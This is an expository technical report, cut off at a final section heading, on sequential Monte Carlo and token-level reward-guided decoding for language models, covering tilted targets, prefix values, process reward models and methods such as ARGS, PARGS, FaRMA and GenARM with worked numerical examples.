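# Sequential Monte Carlo and reward-guided search for language model decoding

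## Language models, reward models and sequential Monte Carlo

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text, without changing its weights. The language model proposes pieces of text, a second model or a program scores the text so far, and an algorithm directs further computation to the unfinished texts that score well. This takes more computation per answer, but users hope it will produce a correct proof, a program that passes its tests or a reply that people prefer.

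Sequential Monte Carlo is one such procedure. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s, often under the name particle filtering, for problems such as locating a robot from noisy sensor readings. It keeps a population of guesses, extends each one a little, weights each one by how well it fits the evidence, and then copies the guesses with high weights and drops those with low weights. In language modelling, the guesses are partial texts and the evidence is a score.

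### Text, one piece at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding program draws one, appends it and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

$$p(x_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}),$$

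where $x_t$ is the piece added at step $t$ and the prompt stays in the background. An unfinished output, meaning everything generated so far after the prompt, is a prefix. The model that supplies $p$ is the base model. The pieces need not be single tokens: a program can let the base model write fifty tokens, or a whole line of reasoning, between two scorings, and the formula still holds with $x_t$ standing for the larger piece. The general name for the piece is an action unit.

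Ordinary decoding uses next-token probabilities, but a likely sequence of tokens may not be a correct proof. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, attribute this problem to single mistakes, because a solution soon becomes unrecoverable after one early error. Later models sometimes notice and repair their own errors, but an early choice can still determine most of what follows.

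For example, suppose an answer has two units. The first is either A, which the base model writes with probability 0.8, or B, with probability 0.2. In an algebra problem, A might be the routine opening, which leads into a calculation the model usually gets wrong, and B might be a less obvious substitution that makes the rest easy. The second unit finishes the answer, which is correct with probability 0.1 after A and 0.6 after B. On its own, the base model is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

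### Reward models and best-of-N

A reward model gives a text a numerical score for quality or correctness. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the common design as a transformer network whose last layer outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs of replies to give a higher score to the one somebody marked as better. Wu also counts plain programs, such as a compiler or a rule that checks the final answer, as reward models in the broad sense.

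An outcome reward model scores finished answers. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built an early one for grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned a generator briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. Labelling this way takes little effort but is a little crude, because faulty reasoning that reaches the right number counts as right.

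A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of an unfinished answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. Their PRM learned to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. They ranked whole solutions by the product of the step probabilities, which is the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct.

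Both groups used their scores for best-of-N, which samples N finished answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 1,860 samples per problem, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and it beat their outcome reward model at every N. Because the two large models had been trained on different data, the team repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, and step labels again gave better results. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their smaller verifier rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. They suspected that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scores highly. Any search that relies on an imperfect scorer runs this risk.

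Best-of-N also wastes compute. In the A/B case, with a perfect checker at the end and N = 4, at least one draft is correct with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. But on average four fifths of the drafts open with A, and the program completes all of them even though nine in ten will fail. If a score computed after the first unit could show that B is more promising, that compute would be better spent on drafts that open with B.

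### The tilted target

An algorithm could simply hunt for the highest-scoring text. Work on sequential Monte Carlo usually has a milder aim, a random draw from the distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, r(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\, r(x),$$

where $r(x) \ge 0$ is the reward of the finished text and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the tilted target: the base model's distribution, tilted towards reward. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out how many tasks have this form. The reward may be a preference model's output or a verifier's estimate of correctness, and for safety testing it may be the probability that a text is harmful, so that the sampler goes looking for bad behaviour on purpose.

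When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers and renormalised. In the A/B case, correct answers have a total probability of 0.20, of which 0.08 begins with A and 0.12 with B. The target therefore puts 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. The base model's most probable opening keeps a substantial share because some correct answers begin with it.

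For graded rewards, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the tilt instead of $r$. The resulting distribution exactly maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model (a measure of how far one distribution is from another). Fine-tuning from human feedback commonly uses the same objective. A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to reward and less to staying near the base model. Everything below holds for either tilt, with $r$ standing for whichever non-negative quantity multiplies $p$.

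Rohatgi and colleagues give two reasons to sample even when the goal is high reward. They cite evidence that sampling is more robust to imperfect scorers than reward maximisation is. They also construct a case where methods designed to maximise reward achieve less of it than a sampler does, even with exact scores for every prefix.

Best-of-N generally samples from a different distribution than the target. The difference is slight with an exact right-or-wrong checker, because picking a correct draft at random gives a draw from the target whenever at least one draft is correct. The difference can be larger with graded rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a toy example with three possible outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Under a target proportional to probability times reward, their shares are about 14%,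 38% and 48%, but best-of-50 returns the third output 92% of the time. The paper's method instead chooses among the N finished drafts at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where λ has the same role as β. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen draft converges to the corresponding tilted target, with a KL divergence that shrinks like 1/N.

That still requires writing every draft to the end, as does rejection sampling, which draws finished texts and accepts each with probability proportional to its reward. The A/B case needs five drafts on average for one correct answer. But if a longer answer has twenty units and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently, only about one draft in a million is fully correct. A sampler that could reject bad units one by one would need to draw about forty units.

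### The value of a prefix

To work unit by unit, an algorithm needs to know what the tilted target implies for unfinished texts. Write the target's probability for a prefix as a sum over all the ways to finish it:

$$\pi^*(x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x_{t+1:T}} p(x_{1:t})\, p(x_{t+1:T}\mid x_{1:t})\, r(x_{1:T}).$$

The factor $p(x_{1:t})$ does not depend on the ending, so it comes out of the sum. What remains inside is an average of the final reward over the base model's own continuations. Call it the prefix value:

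$$V^*(x_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\, r(x_{1:T}) \mid x_{1:t} \,\right], \qquad \pi^*(x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(x_{1:t})\,V^*(x_{1:t})}{Z}.$$

Weighting each prefix by its value therefore gives exactly its marginal probability under the target. The value of the empty prefix is $Z$. In the example, $V^*(A)=0.1$ and $V^*(B)=0.6$, and 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.4, which is the marginal probability of $A$ under the target.

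Dividing the formula for one prefix by the formula for the prefix one unit shorter gives the target's probabilities for the next unit:

$$\pi^*(x_{t}\mid x_{1:t-1}) = p(x_{t}\mid x_{1:t-1})\,\frac{V^*(x_{1:t})}{V^*(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

If the values were known exactly, a program could draw an exact sample from the target in a single pass, without any search, by multiplying the base model's next-unit probabilities by these ratios and drawing one unit at a time. The value of a prefix is also the average value of its one-unit extensions, and one way researchers train approximations is to use this recursion.

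$V^*$ is an average over what the base model would write, so a stronger base model would have different values for the same prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues warn against confusing it with the best reward reachable from a prefix, which is what "value" often means in reinforcement learning. Both A and B can lead to a correct answer, so the best reachable reward is 1 for both and doesn't distinguish them.

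Computing this sum is usually infeasible because it runs over every possible ending. Practical algorithms therefore use an estimate, the prefix score $\hat V$. This estimate may come from a PRM, a hand-written check, a few sampled continuations, or a network trained for the purpose, which Zhao and colleagues call a twist function.

### Step correctness is a different quantity

Theorists often treat a PRM as a source of $\hat V$, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a PRM as an approximate value function. Not every model called a PRM fits that definition. Lightman and colleagues' PRM predicts whether a step is correct, but the base model can still be unlikely to succeed after a correct step. Every statement in the A opening may be true, so a good judge of steps would score it near 1, ten times its value as a prefix.

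The literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) in both senses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for step correctness and mentions the other sense in a footnote. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far, which is $V^*$ for a right-or-wrong reward. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, uses "PRM" for a model that evaluates the current step and "value model" for one that predicts whether the solution will be correct.

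Training data blurs the distinction further. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers label a step automatically by sampling several continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual methods. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, while a hard label is 1 if any of them does. Only the soft label estimates the prefix value. With eight continuations, a hard label would be 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57 after A and almost always after B, so a sixfold difference in value would become a less than twofold difference in the average label.

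Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples with one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples. The PRM trained on automatic labels was much worse at locating the first wrong step, with an average F1 score (which balances performance on flawed and sound solutions) of 40.1 against 56.5. It was slightly better at choosing the best of eight finished solutions, at 65.9% against 64.9%, but a one-point lead is weak evidence either way, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues count the error-location result against automatic labels, which is reasonable because they wanted a model that finds errors. For steering a half-written answer, automatic labels have an advantage because they estimate future success, which is the quantity the sampler needs. However, as *SCAN* (2025) points out, these labels measure the chance of success of the model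 that wrote the continuations, which may not be the model being steered.

A model trained only on outcome labels can come closer to estimating the prefix value than a PRM. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier predicts after every token whether the finished solution will be correct, and they describe it as a token-level value function. It estimates the prefix value for the generator that wrote the training solutions.

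### One cycle of sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo uses the imperfect scores as they are, but samples in a way that can remove the effect of their errors. It keeps N partial texts, called particles, and uses a sequence of intermediate targets, each proportional to $p(x_{1:t})\,\hat V(x_{1:t})$. The score for a finished text is its actual reward, so the last target is the tilted target however poor the earlier ones were. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) divides the cycle into three operations.

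1. Propose. Extend every particle by one unit, drawn from a distribution $q$, the proposal. Often $q$ is the base model itself.
2. Weight. Give every particle a number that corrects for the gap between how it arose and how often it should occur.
3. Resample. Draw N particles from the current N, with replacement and in proportion to weight, so that some are copied and others disappear. Then make the weights equal again and return to the first operation.

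The weight follows from the intermediate targets. A particle starts the cycle as an approximate draw from the previous target and then receives a unit from $q$. It ought to be a draw from the new target. The weight is the new target divided by the old target times the proposal, and after cancelling the shared factors it reads

$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}\cdot\frac{\hat V(x_{1:t})}{\hat V(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

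The first fraction corrects for a proposal that differs from the base model. When the base model is the proposal, as in the main results of *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026), this fraction is 1 and the weight is the new prefix's score divided by the old one's. This report calls this the ratio rule. In the example, with exact values, a particle that draws A gets weight 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and one that draws B gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. A better proposal would draw A and B with their target probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6. The first fraction would then be 2 for A and 1/3 for B, so both weights would be exactly 1 and resampling would have nothing to correct.

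Now multiply the ratios along a whole text:

$$\frac{\hat V(x_{1:1})}{\hat V(\varnothing)}\cdot\frac{\hat V(x_{1:2})}{\hat V(x_{1:1})}\cdots\frac{r(x_{1:T})}{\hat V(x_{1:T-1})} = \frac{r(x_{1:T})}{\hat V(\varnothing)}.$$

When each weight is the ratio of the new score to the previous one, every intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels in the product. This leaves the final reward divided by the score of the empty prefix, which is the same for all particles. If a scorer overrates a prefix, resampling makes too many copies of it, but each copy later carries a proportionately smaller weight. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes particle filters that weight by the new score alone. The intermediate scores then multiply instead of cancelling, which changes the target.

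The cancellation requires a nonzero score for every prefix that could still lead to a reward. A prefix with score zero gets weight zero and is permanently dropped, so giving zero to a prefix that could still earn reward removes part of the target, and adding particles does not restore it. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) avoids this by giving a prefix zero only if no ending could earn any reward. Among scores that meet the condition, the same paper identifies the prefix value as the choice that minimises the variance of the weights.

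### When to resample

Because the ratios cancel, the intermediate scores have no effect without resampling, and the method amounts to generating N complete drafts and choosing among them in proportion to reward. The weights then also become very uneven over a long text. The tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) shows this on a simple numerical model with ten particles. After 40 steps, the average log-probability per step under the target was −9.86 without resampling and −2.77 with it.

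Resampling has costs of its own. It adds randomness in the short run, since a decent particle can vanish by bad luck, and it thins out ancestry. After enough rounds all surviving particles may descend from a single early one, so that N finished answers share the same opening. Many implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. The usual gauge is the effective sample size,

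$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar w_i^{\,2}},$$

where $\bar w_i$ are the weights after scaling them to sum to one. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds everything. The tutorial gives N/2 as a common threshold. A particle that skips a resampling carries its old weight into the next cycle and multiplies it by the new ratio.

The effective sample size measures only how even the weights are, so it can be higher under a worse scorer. If three of four particles drew A and one drew B, exact values give scaled weights of 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 2/3, and an effective sample size of 2.1. A scorer that reverses the order of A and B, rating A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, gives weights of 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and an effective sample size of 3.8.

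### Two ways to lose B

The cancellation works even with the same bad scorer if the number of particles is unlimited. At the first unit, 80% of particles draw A and 20% draw B, and resampling on the wrong scores raises A's share to 0.48/0.54, or 89%. At the second unit, 10% of the A particles finish correctly, each with weight 1/0.6, and 60% of the B particles finish correctly, each with weight 1/0.3. The total weights are 0.148 for A and 0.222 for B, or shares of 40% and 60%.

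| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True prefix value | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Share under the tilted target | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong prefix score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share after resampling on the wrong scores | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Weight of a correct finish | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Final share of the weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The general result behind this, stated by Zhao and colleagues, is that sequential Monte Carlo gives an unbiased estimate of $Z$ whatever the intermediate scores. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but this doesn't guarantee a good result from a user's single run with a handful of particles. A later weight can correct a prefix's share of the population only if that prefix is still there.

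With four particles and one resampling after the first unit, all four particles draw A with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, which eliminates B before any scoring. With exact values, B is missing from about 41% of runs in total, because if any particles draw B, together they hold at least two thirds of the weight and B nearly always survives resampling. Under the wrong scores, a lone B particle holds only a seventh of the weight and disappears 54% of the time, and B is missing from about 66% of runs overall.

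The wrong scores reduce accuracy as well as efficiency. With an exact check at the end, four particles guided by exact values produce a correct answer 68% of the time, but four guided by the wrong scores do so only 49% of the time. That is worse than best-of-four, which scores only complete answers and is correct 59% of the time.

Extra particles help with both problems, but at different rates. With sixteen particles, the chance that no particle proposes B falls to about 3%, which is nearly all of the risk of losing B when the values are exact. With the wrong scores, B is still missing from about 23% of runs. A proposal that favours promising units addresses the rarity directly, but identifying those units again requires a good estimate of the prefix value.

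Golowich and colleagues base their theory on the same two quantities. The first is the scorer's error, and the second, which they call action-level coverage, is the largest factor by which the target makes a next unit more likely than the base model does. They also compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-N on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, running each method 100 times per problem with 32 particles or 32 samples. Sequential Monte Carlo was more accurate on most of the problems, so process reward models used in practice can do much better than the scorer that prefers A.

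## Scoring every next token with a reward model

The smallest action unit is one token. A single pass of the base model gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a decoder can compare many next tokens before choosing one. Token-level methods therefore often keep one text instead of a population of particles. At each step, they score the most likely next tokens with a reward model, adjust their probabilities based on the scores, and pick one.

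### The scoring rule and its price

Two early methods set the pattern: reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, from Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, and ARGS, short for "alignment as reward-guided search", from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*. Both take the k most probable next tokens under the base model, append each one in turn to the prefix, and run the reward model on the k extended prefixes. A candidate token $v$ then gets the total

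$$s(v) = \log p(v \mid x_{1:t-1}) + \alpha\, R(x_{1:t-1}, v),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's output and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. (ARGS adds the reward to "the model's assigned output" for the token, and RAD to the logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant.) The greedy version of ARGS takes the token with the highest total. RAD, and a second version of ARGS, draw a token at random from the k candidates with probabilities that grow with $\exp(s)$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still gives this rule as the general form of token-level guidance, with methods differing mainly in where the score comes from.

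The rule resembles the exact one for the tilted target, which multiplies each token's probability by the value of the extended prefix. The two agree if $\exp(\alpha R)$ is proportional to that value, but neither ARGS nor RAD trains its reward model to make this true. ARGS uses an ordinary outcome reward model. RAD's model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how people would label the finished text, and even a perfect prediction of this kind favors high-reward tokens too strongly. In the earlier example, openings A and B have success rates of 0.1 and 0.6. If the target tilts by $\exp(10r)$, B's value is about six times A's, so B should open 60% of texts. But $\exp(10 \times 0.6)$ is 148 times $\exp(10 \times 0.1)$, so the rule would choose B 97% of the time. Someone who only wants correct answers may welcome this difference from the target distribution.

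Each token requires one pass of the base model and k passes of the reward model. A 128-token reply with k = 10, the main ARGS setting, takes 1,280 reward calls. Deng and Raffel reduce the computation in each call by using a reward model that reads only left to right. Its internal results for earlier tokens never change, so the program can store them and process just the new token each time. By their count of arithmetic operations with k = 20, a small GPT-2 reward model multiplies the computation for decoding from GPT-2 Large by 3.4, but adds only 3% for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The stored results also take up memory, which slows generation further.

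Deng and Raffel, who invented this steering method, found that it worked on the tasks they chose. To test it on toxicity, they sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt from GPT-2 Large. At a steering strength of 100, the chance that at least one was toxic fell from 25.7% to 0.5%, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. At strength 300, the chance was 0.1% and perplexity was 20.0.

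Khanov and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on conversations from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. Average reward rose from 5.73 with greedy decoding to 6.87. They computed that average with the same reward model they steered with, so their test using GPT-4 as a judge is more informative. GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply at least as good as the greedy one on 64% of 300 prompts. Stronger steering raised the average reward up to a point and then lowered it. Even at the chosen setting, one sample reply, about winter gloves, has seven consecutive sentences that begin "They are also".

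### What the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open

ARGS scores prefixes with a model that has learned only from finished replies. The training data are pairs in which someone preferred a reply $y_w$ to a reply $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first reply wins:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(R(y_w) - R(y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

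The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the two replies score equally, the loss is 0.69, and if the preferred reply scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change it.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a wine stain, and the data contain one pair, in which "Blot it with salt" beats "Rub it with soap". Two reward models could score the texts as follows.

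| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Blot it with salt" | 2 | 2 |
| "Rub it with soap" | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Prefix "Blot" | 1.5 | −3 |
| Prefix "Rub" | 0.2 | 4 |
| Chance of choosing "Blot" | 79% | 0.1% |

The last row assumes that the base model assigns both openings the same probability and that α is 1. The two prefix scores never enter the loss, so training could produce either model, even though Model 2 would steer almost every reply towards the worse answer.

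Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on full answers may assign any value to a prefix. Their proof writes an answer's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The data constrain only the total, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways. For example, every token but the last could contribute zero, and a decoder using that reward model would have no guidance until the final token.

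The theorem describes what the loss permits but does not predict how a trained network behaves. A network uses the same weights to score every text, so it cannot set each prefix score separately. Finished answers also vary in length, so a prefix may look much like a short answer the network has seen. In Rashid and colleagues' own summarisation test, ARGS reached an average reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for unsteered sampling, which would be hard to explain if the prefix scores were noise.

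In a direct check, two people judged which of two partial summaries looked more promising. The full-answer reward model agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time at a quarter, half and three quarters of full length, compared with 80% for complete summaries. Agreement on partial summaries was close to chance, but this is weak evidence because there were only ten pairs at each length, even before removing ties.

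Rashid and colleagues mention RAD alongside ARGS as exposed to the problem, but this seems wrong because RAD's loss covers every prefix of every training text, with more emphasis on longer prefixes. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that the loss pulls a prefix's score towards a weighted average of the labels of the training texts that begin with it. RAD's scores therefore have a definite meaning, although they average over the continuations people wrote in the training data, while the prefix value averages over those the base model would write.

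### Training on prefixes

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry loss to prefixes as well as full answers. They cut both answers of a pair after the same number of tokens and train the reward model to score the winner's prefix above the loser's, so each prefix inherits the label of its full answer. In the wine example, this would put "Blot" above "Rub". They call the resulting decoder PARGS. Training on every cut would take a lot of compute, so they sample cuts at random. On the summarisation data, gains levelled off once there were about one and a half times as many sampled prefixes as full answers.

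The label a prefix inherits from its full answer can be wrong, because a losing answer may start well and go wrong only in its last sentence. The argument for using these labels anyway is that the errors average out. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes would give the probability that a full answer beginning with the first beats one beginning with the second. This also requires the preferences to fit a single scale. If prefix 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3 and 3 usually beats 1, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

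PARGS was tested on Reddit summaries, HH-RLHF dialogue and UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. A separate full-answer reward model scored 100 outputs per method. Standard errors are mostly near 0.2 in the first two columns and 0.1 in the third.

| Average reward | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
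| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

ARGS is greedy here, so the fairest test of prefix training is to compare it with the greedy version of PARGS. Prefix training helped on summaries but made no difference on dialogue, where even the sampling version of PARGS was statistically indistinguishable from ARGS. Best-of-10 was clearly the best method on the two tasks with 7-billion-parameter base models. GPT-4's judgments followed a similar pattern. It preferred PARGS to best-of-10 on 55% of the summaries, but on only 36% of the dialogues and 29% of the UltraFeedback prompts. Best-of-10 takes more computation on those two tasks because it writes ten answers, while PARGS with a small reward model added about half the base model's own computation on dialogue.

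Good prefix scores would still not make PARGS a sampler from the tilted target. Rashid and colleagues show that its token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different distributions, one that tilts prefixes of length $t$ by their scores and one that does the same at length $t-1$. These are the intermediate targets of sequential Monte Carlo with $\hat V = \exp(\alpha R)$. A particle that drew its token this way would receive the weight

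$$w_t = \frac{\sum_v p(v \mid x_{1:t-1})\, \exp\!\big(\alpha R(x_{1:t-1}, v)\big)}{\exp\!\big(\alpha R(x_{1:t-1})\big)},$$

which falls below 1 when the available tokens are worse than the prefix's own score had promised. Sequential Monte Carlo would then copy that particle less often. A decoder with a single text has nothing to compare it with and throws the number away, so it must carry on from an opening that has turned out badly. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch as the price of a fast procedure.

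### Average reward or best continuation

A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified a flaw in their own earlier fix, prefix training. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* constructs a case with two openings, P and Q. P leads to the best answer and also to two poor ones, while Q leads to a middling answer. In the training data, the best answer beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the poor ones. P's continuations win only one of these three comparisons, so prefix training scores P below Q, although only P can lead to the best answer. P's score depends on how many of its poor continuations happen to be in the data.

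Their second case concerns controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues that trains a prefix scorer to predict the average reward of the base model's continuations. After prefix P, the base model writes an answer with reward 6 or one with reward −6, with equal probability. After prefix Q, it always writes an answer with reward 4. The average reward is 0 for P and 4 for Q, so controlled decoding scores Q higher.

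Whether this is suboptimal, as Rashid and colleagues call it, depends on what the score is for. If the base model will finish the text without help, the goal is expected reward under that model, and Q is the better choice. P is better if a later search can reliably find the answer worth 6, because the goal is then the reward of the best continuation. The tilted target lies between these two goals. With the tilt $\exp(r/\beta)$, the value of a prefix is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the base model's continuations, and taking $\beta$ times its logarithm converts it to the scale of the rewards.

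| Score of the prefix | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 4 |
| Tilted value, β = 6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Tilted value, β = 1 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Best continuation | 6 | 4 |

The preference switches from Q to P as β drops below about 3. The tilted value approaches the average as β grows and the value of the best continuation as β shrinks. Sampling with a small β therefore already comes close to Rashid and colleagues' goal, which is a poor fit for someone who wants to stay near the base model.

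They argue that a prefix score should not depend on the base model, because the base model is what needs improving. That is reasonable when the decoder will steer strongly at every later token. It is riskier when the steering is weak, or when the good continuation needs a token outside the top k. For right-or-wrong rewards, scoring a prefix by its best continuation also fails to separate openings such as A and B, so the decoder must rely entirely on later scores.

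### One call for the whole vocabulary

To train a best-continuation score, Rashid and colleagues require each prefix to score as high as its best one-token extension:

$$R(x_{1:t}) = \max_{v} R(x_{1:t}, v).$$

Applying this equation repeatedly until the end of the text gives every prefix the reward of the best full answer that starts with it. An ordinary reward model would need a separate call for every token in the vocabulary to compute the maximum. FaRMA instead has the architecture of a language model, so it reads the prefix once and outputs a score for every possible next token. Training alternates between two losses. The Bradley–Terry loss on full answers sets the scores at the end, and a squared penalty for violating the equation passes those scores back to shorter prefixes.

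With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix can then score above one that leads to the best answer. But a real network makes errors, and taking the maximum over tens of thousands of tokens tends to select tokens whose scores are too high. Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method with the same update, is known to have the same problem.

For an average Reddit summary, ARGS called the base model 60 times and the reward model 597 times, while FaRMA called each 53 times. Generating 100 summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 2 minutes without steering, 32 with ARGS, 31 with PARGS and 5 with FaRMA. The average reward was 0.98 without steering, 1.46 with ARGS, 1.56 with PARGS and 2.05 with FaRMA. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on preferences scored about the same as FaRMA, at 2.05 and 2.08.

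On dialogue, FaRMA had an average reward of 1.80, compared with 1.63 for PARGS, but the standard errors were almost 0.2 over 50 samples, so the difference could be due to chance. With a reward model half the size of the base model, FaRMA scored 1.41, the same as ARGS. High reward did not guarantee accuracy. For example, one reply printed in the paper recommends "The Ethics of Autonomy" by the philosopher John Rawls, who did not write a book by that name.

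FaRMA changes the architecture and the training goal together, so these results do not establish that aiming for the best continuation is what raised the reward. A single-call model can have other goals. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define the reward of an answer as the sum of its log-probabilities under a second language model, $\pi_r$, and train that model with the Bradley–Terry loss on full answers. The decoder picks tokens in proportion to

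$$p(v \mid x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r(v \mid x_{1:t-1})^{1/\beta}.$$

They prove that any reward function has an equivalent of this form. Subtracting the same constant from the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no preference, and the constant can be chosen so that the exponentials of the rewards sum to one.

This form also narrows the gap shown in Rashid and colleagues' theorem. Since $\pi_r$ is a probability distribution, the probability of a prefix must equal the total probability of all the answers that begin with it, so the scores of finished answers determine the prefix scores. But the total counts every ending in full, even one that the base model would almost never write, so it is a third goal, different from the average and the best. The proof also concerns whole answers, whereas multiplying two models' probabilities and renormalising after every token generally gives a different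 distribution, for the same reason that PARGS misses the tilted target.

Scoring the whole vocabulary at once makes a reward model less flexible. Its scores form a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each next token. Troshin and colleagues point out that a single-call model builds this table from internal vectors of limited length (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens), so it cannot represent some tables. Their example is a rule that allows certain pairings of first and last names and blocks others, so the score of each last name depends entirely on the first name. In practice, they found that RAD's learned tables were simple enough for a single-call model to fit. A single-call copy of RAD performed about as well as the original at reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment. Both tasks depend heavily on individual words, so the result may not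 carry over to mathematics.

### Tuning the strength, and steering fewer tokens

Later work has extended the single-call approach to several preferences at once. GenARM trains a separate reward model for each preference, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and lets the user set how strongly each one counts during decoding. *PARM* (2025) instead uses one model that takes the desired balance as an input, and *UniARM* (2026) continues this line of work.

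The steering strength still has to be chosen carefully. When Rashid and colleagues varied it for PARGS with k = 10, average reward on summaries fell from 3.88 at a strength of 2 to 2.65 at 2.5. Raising k from 10 to 15 at strength 2 also lowered the reward, to 2.21, perhaps because a longer candidate list includes more tokens that the scorer overrates. The ARGS baseline in *LLMdoctor* (2026) needed a strength of 0.4 instead of 1.5 to avoid incoherent text when a small model guided a larger one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran ARGS at 0.5 on four benchmarks and at 1.0 on a fifth.

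Steering every token may also be unnecessary. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares ways of choosing which tokens to steer. Rules based on position, such as steering only the opening, only partly worked. The most reliable signal was the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. A decoder can then leave the near-certain tokens to the base model and call the reward model only when several tokens are plausible.

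## Choosing among blocks and segments of text

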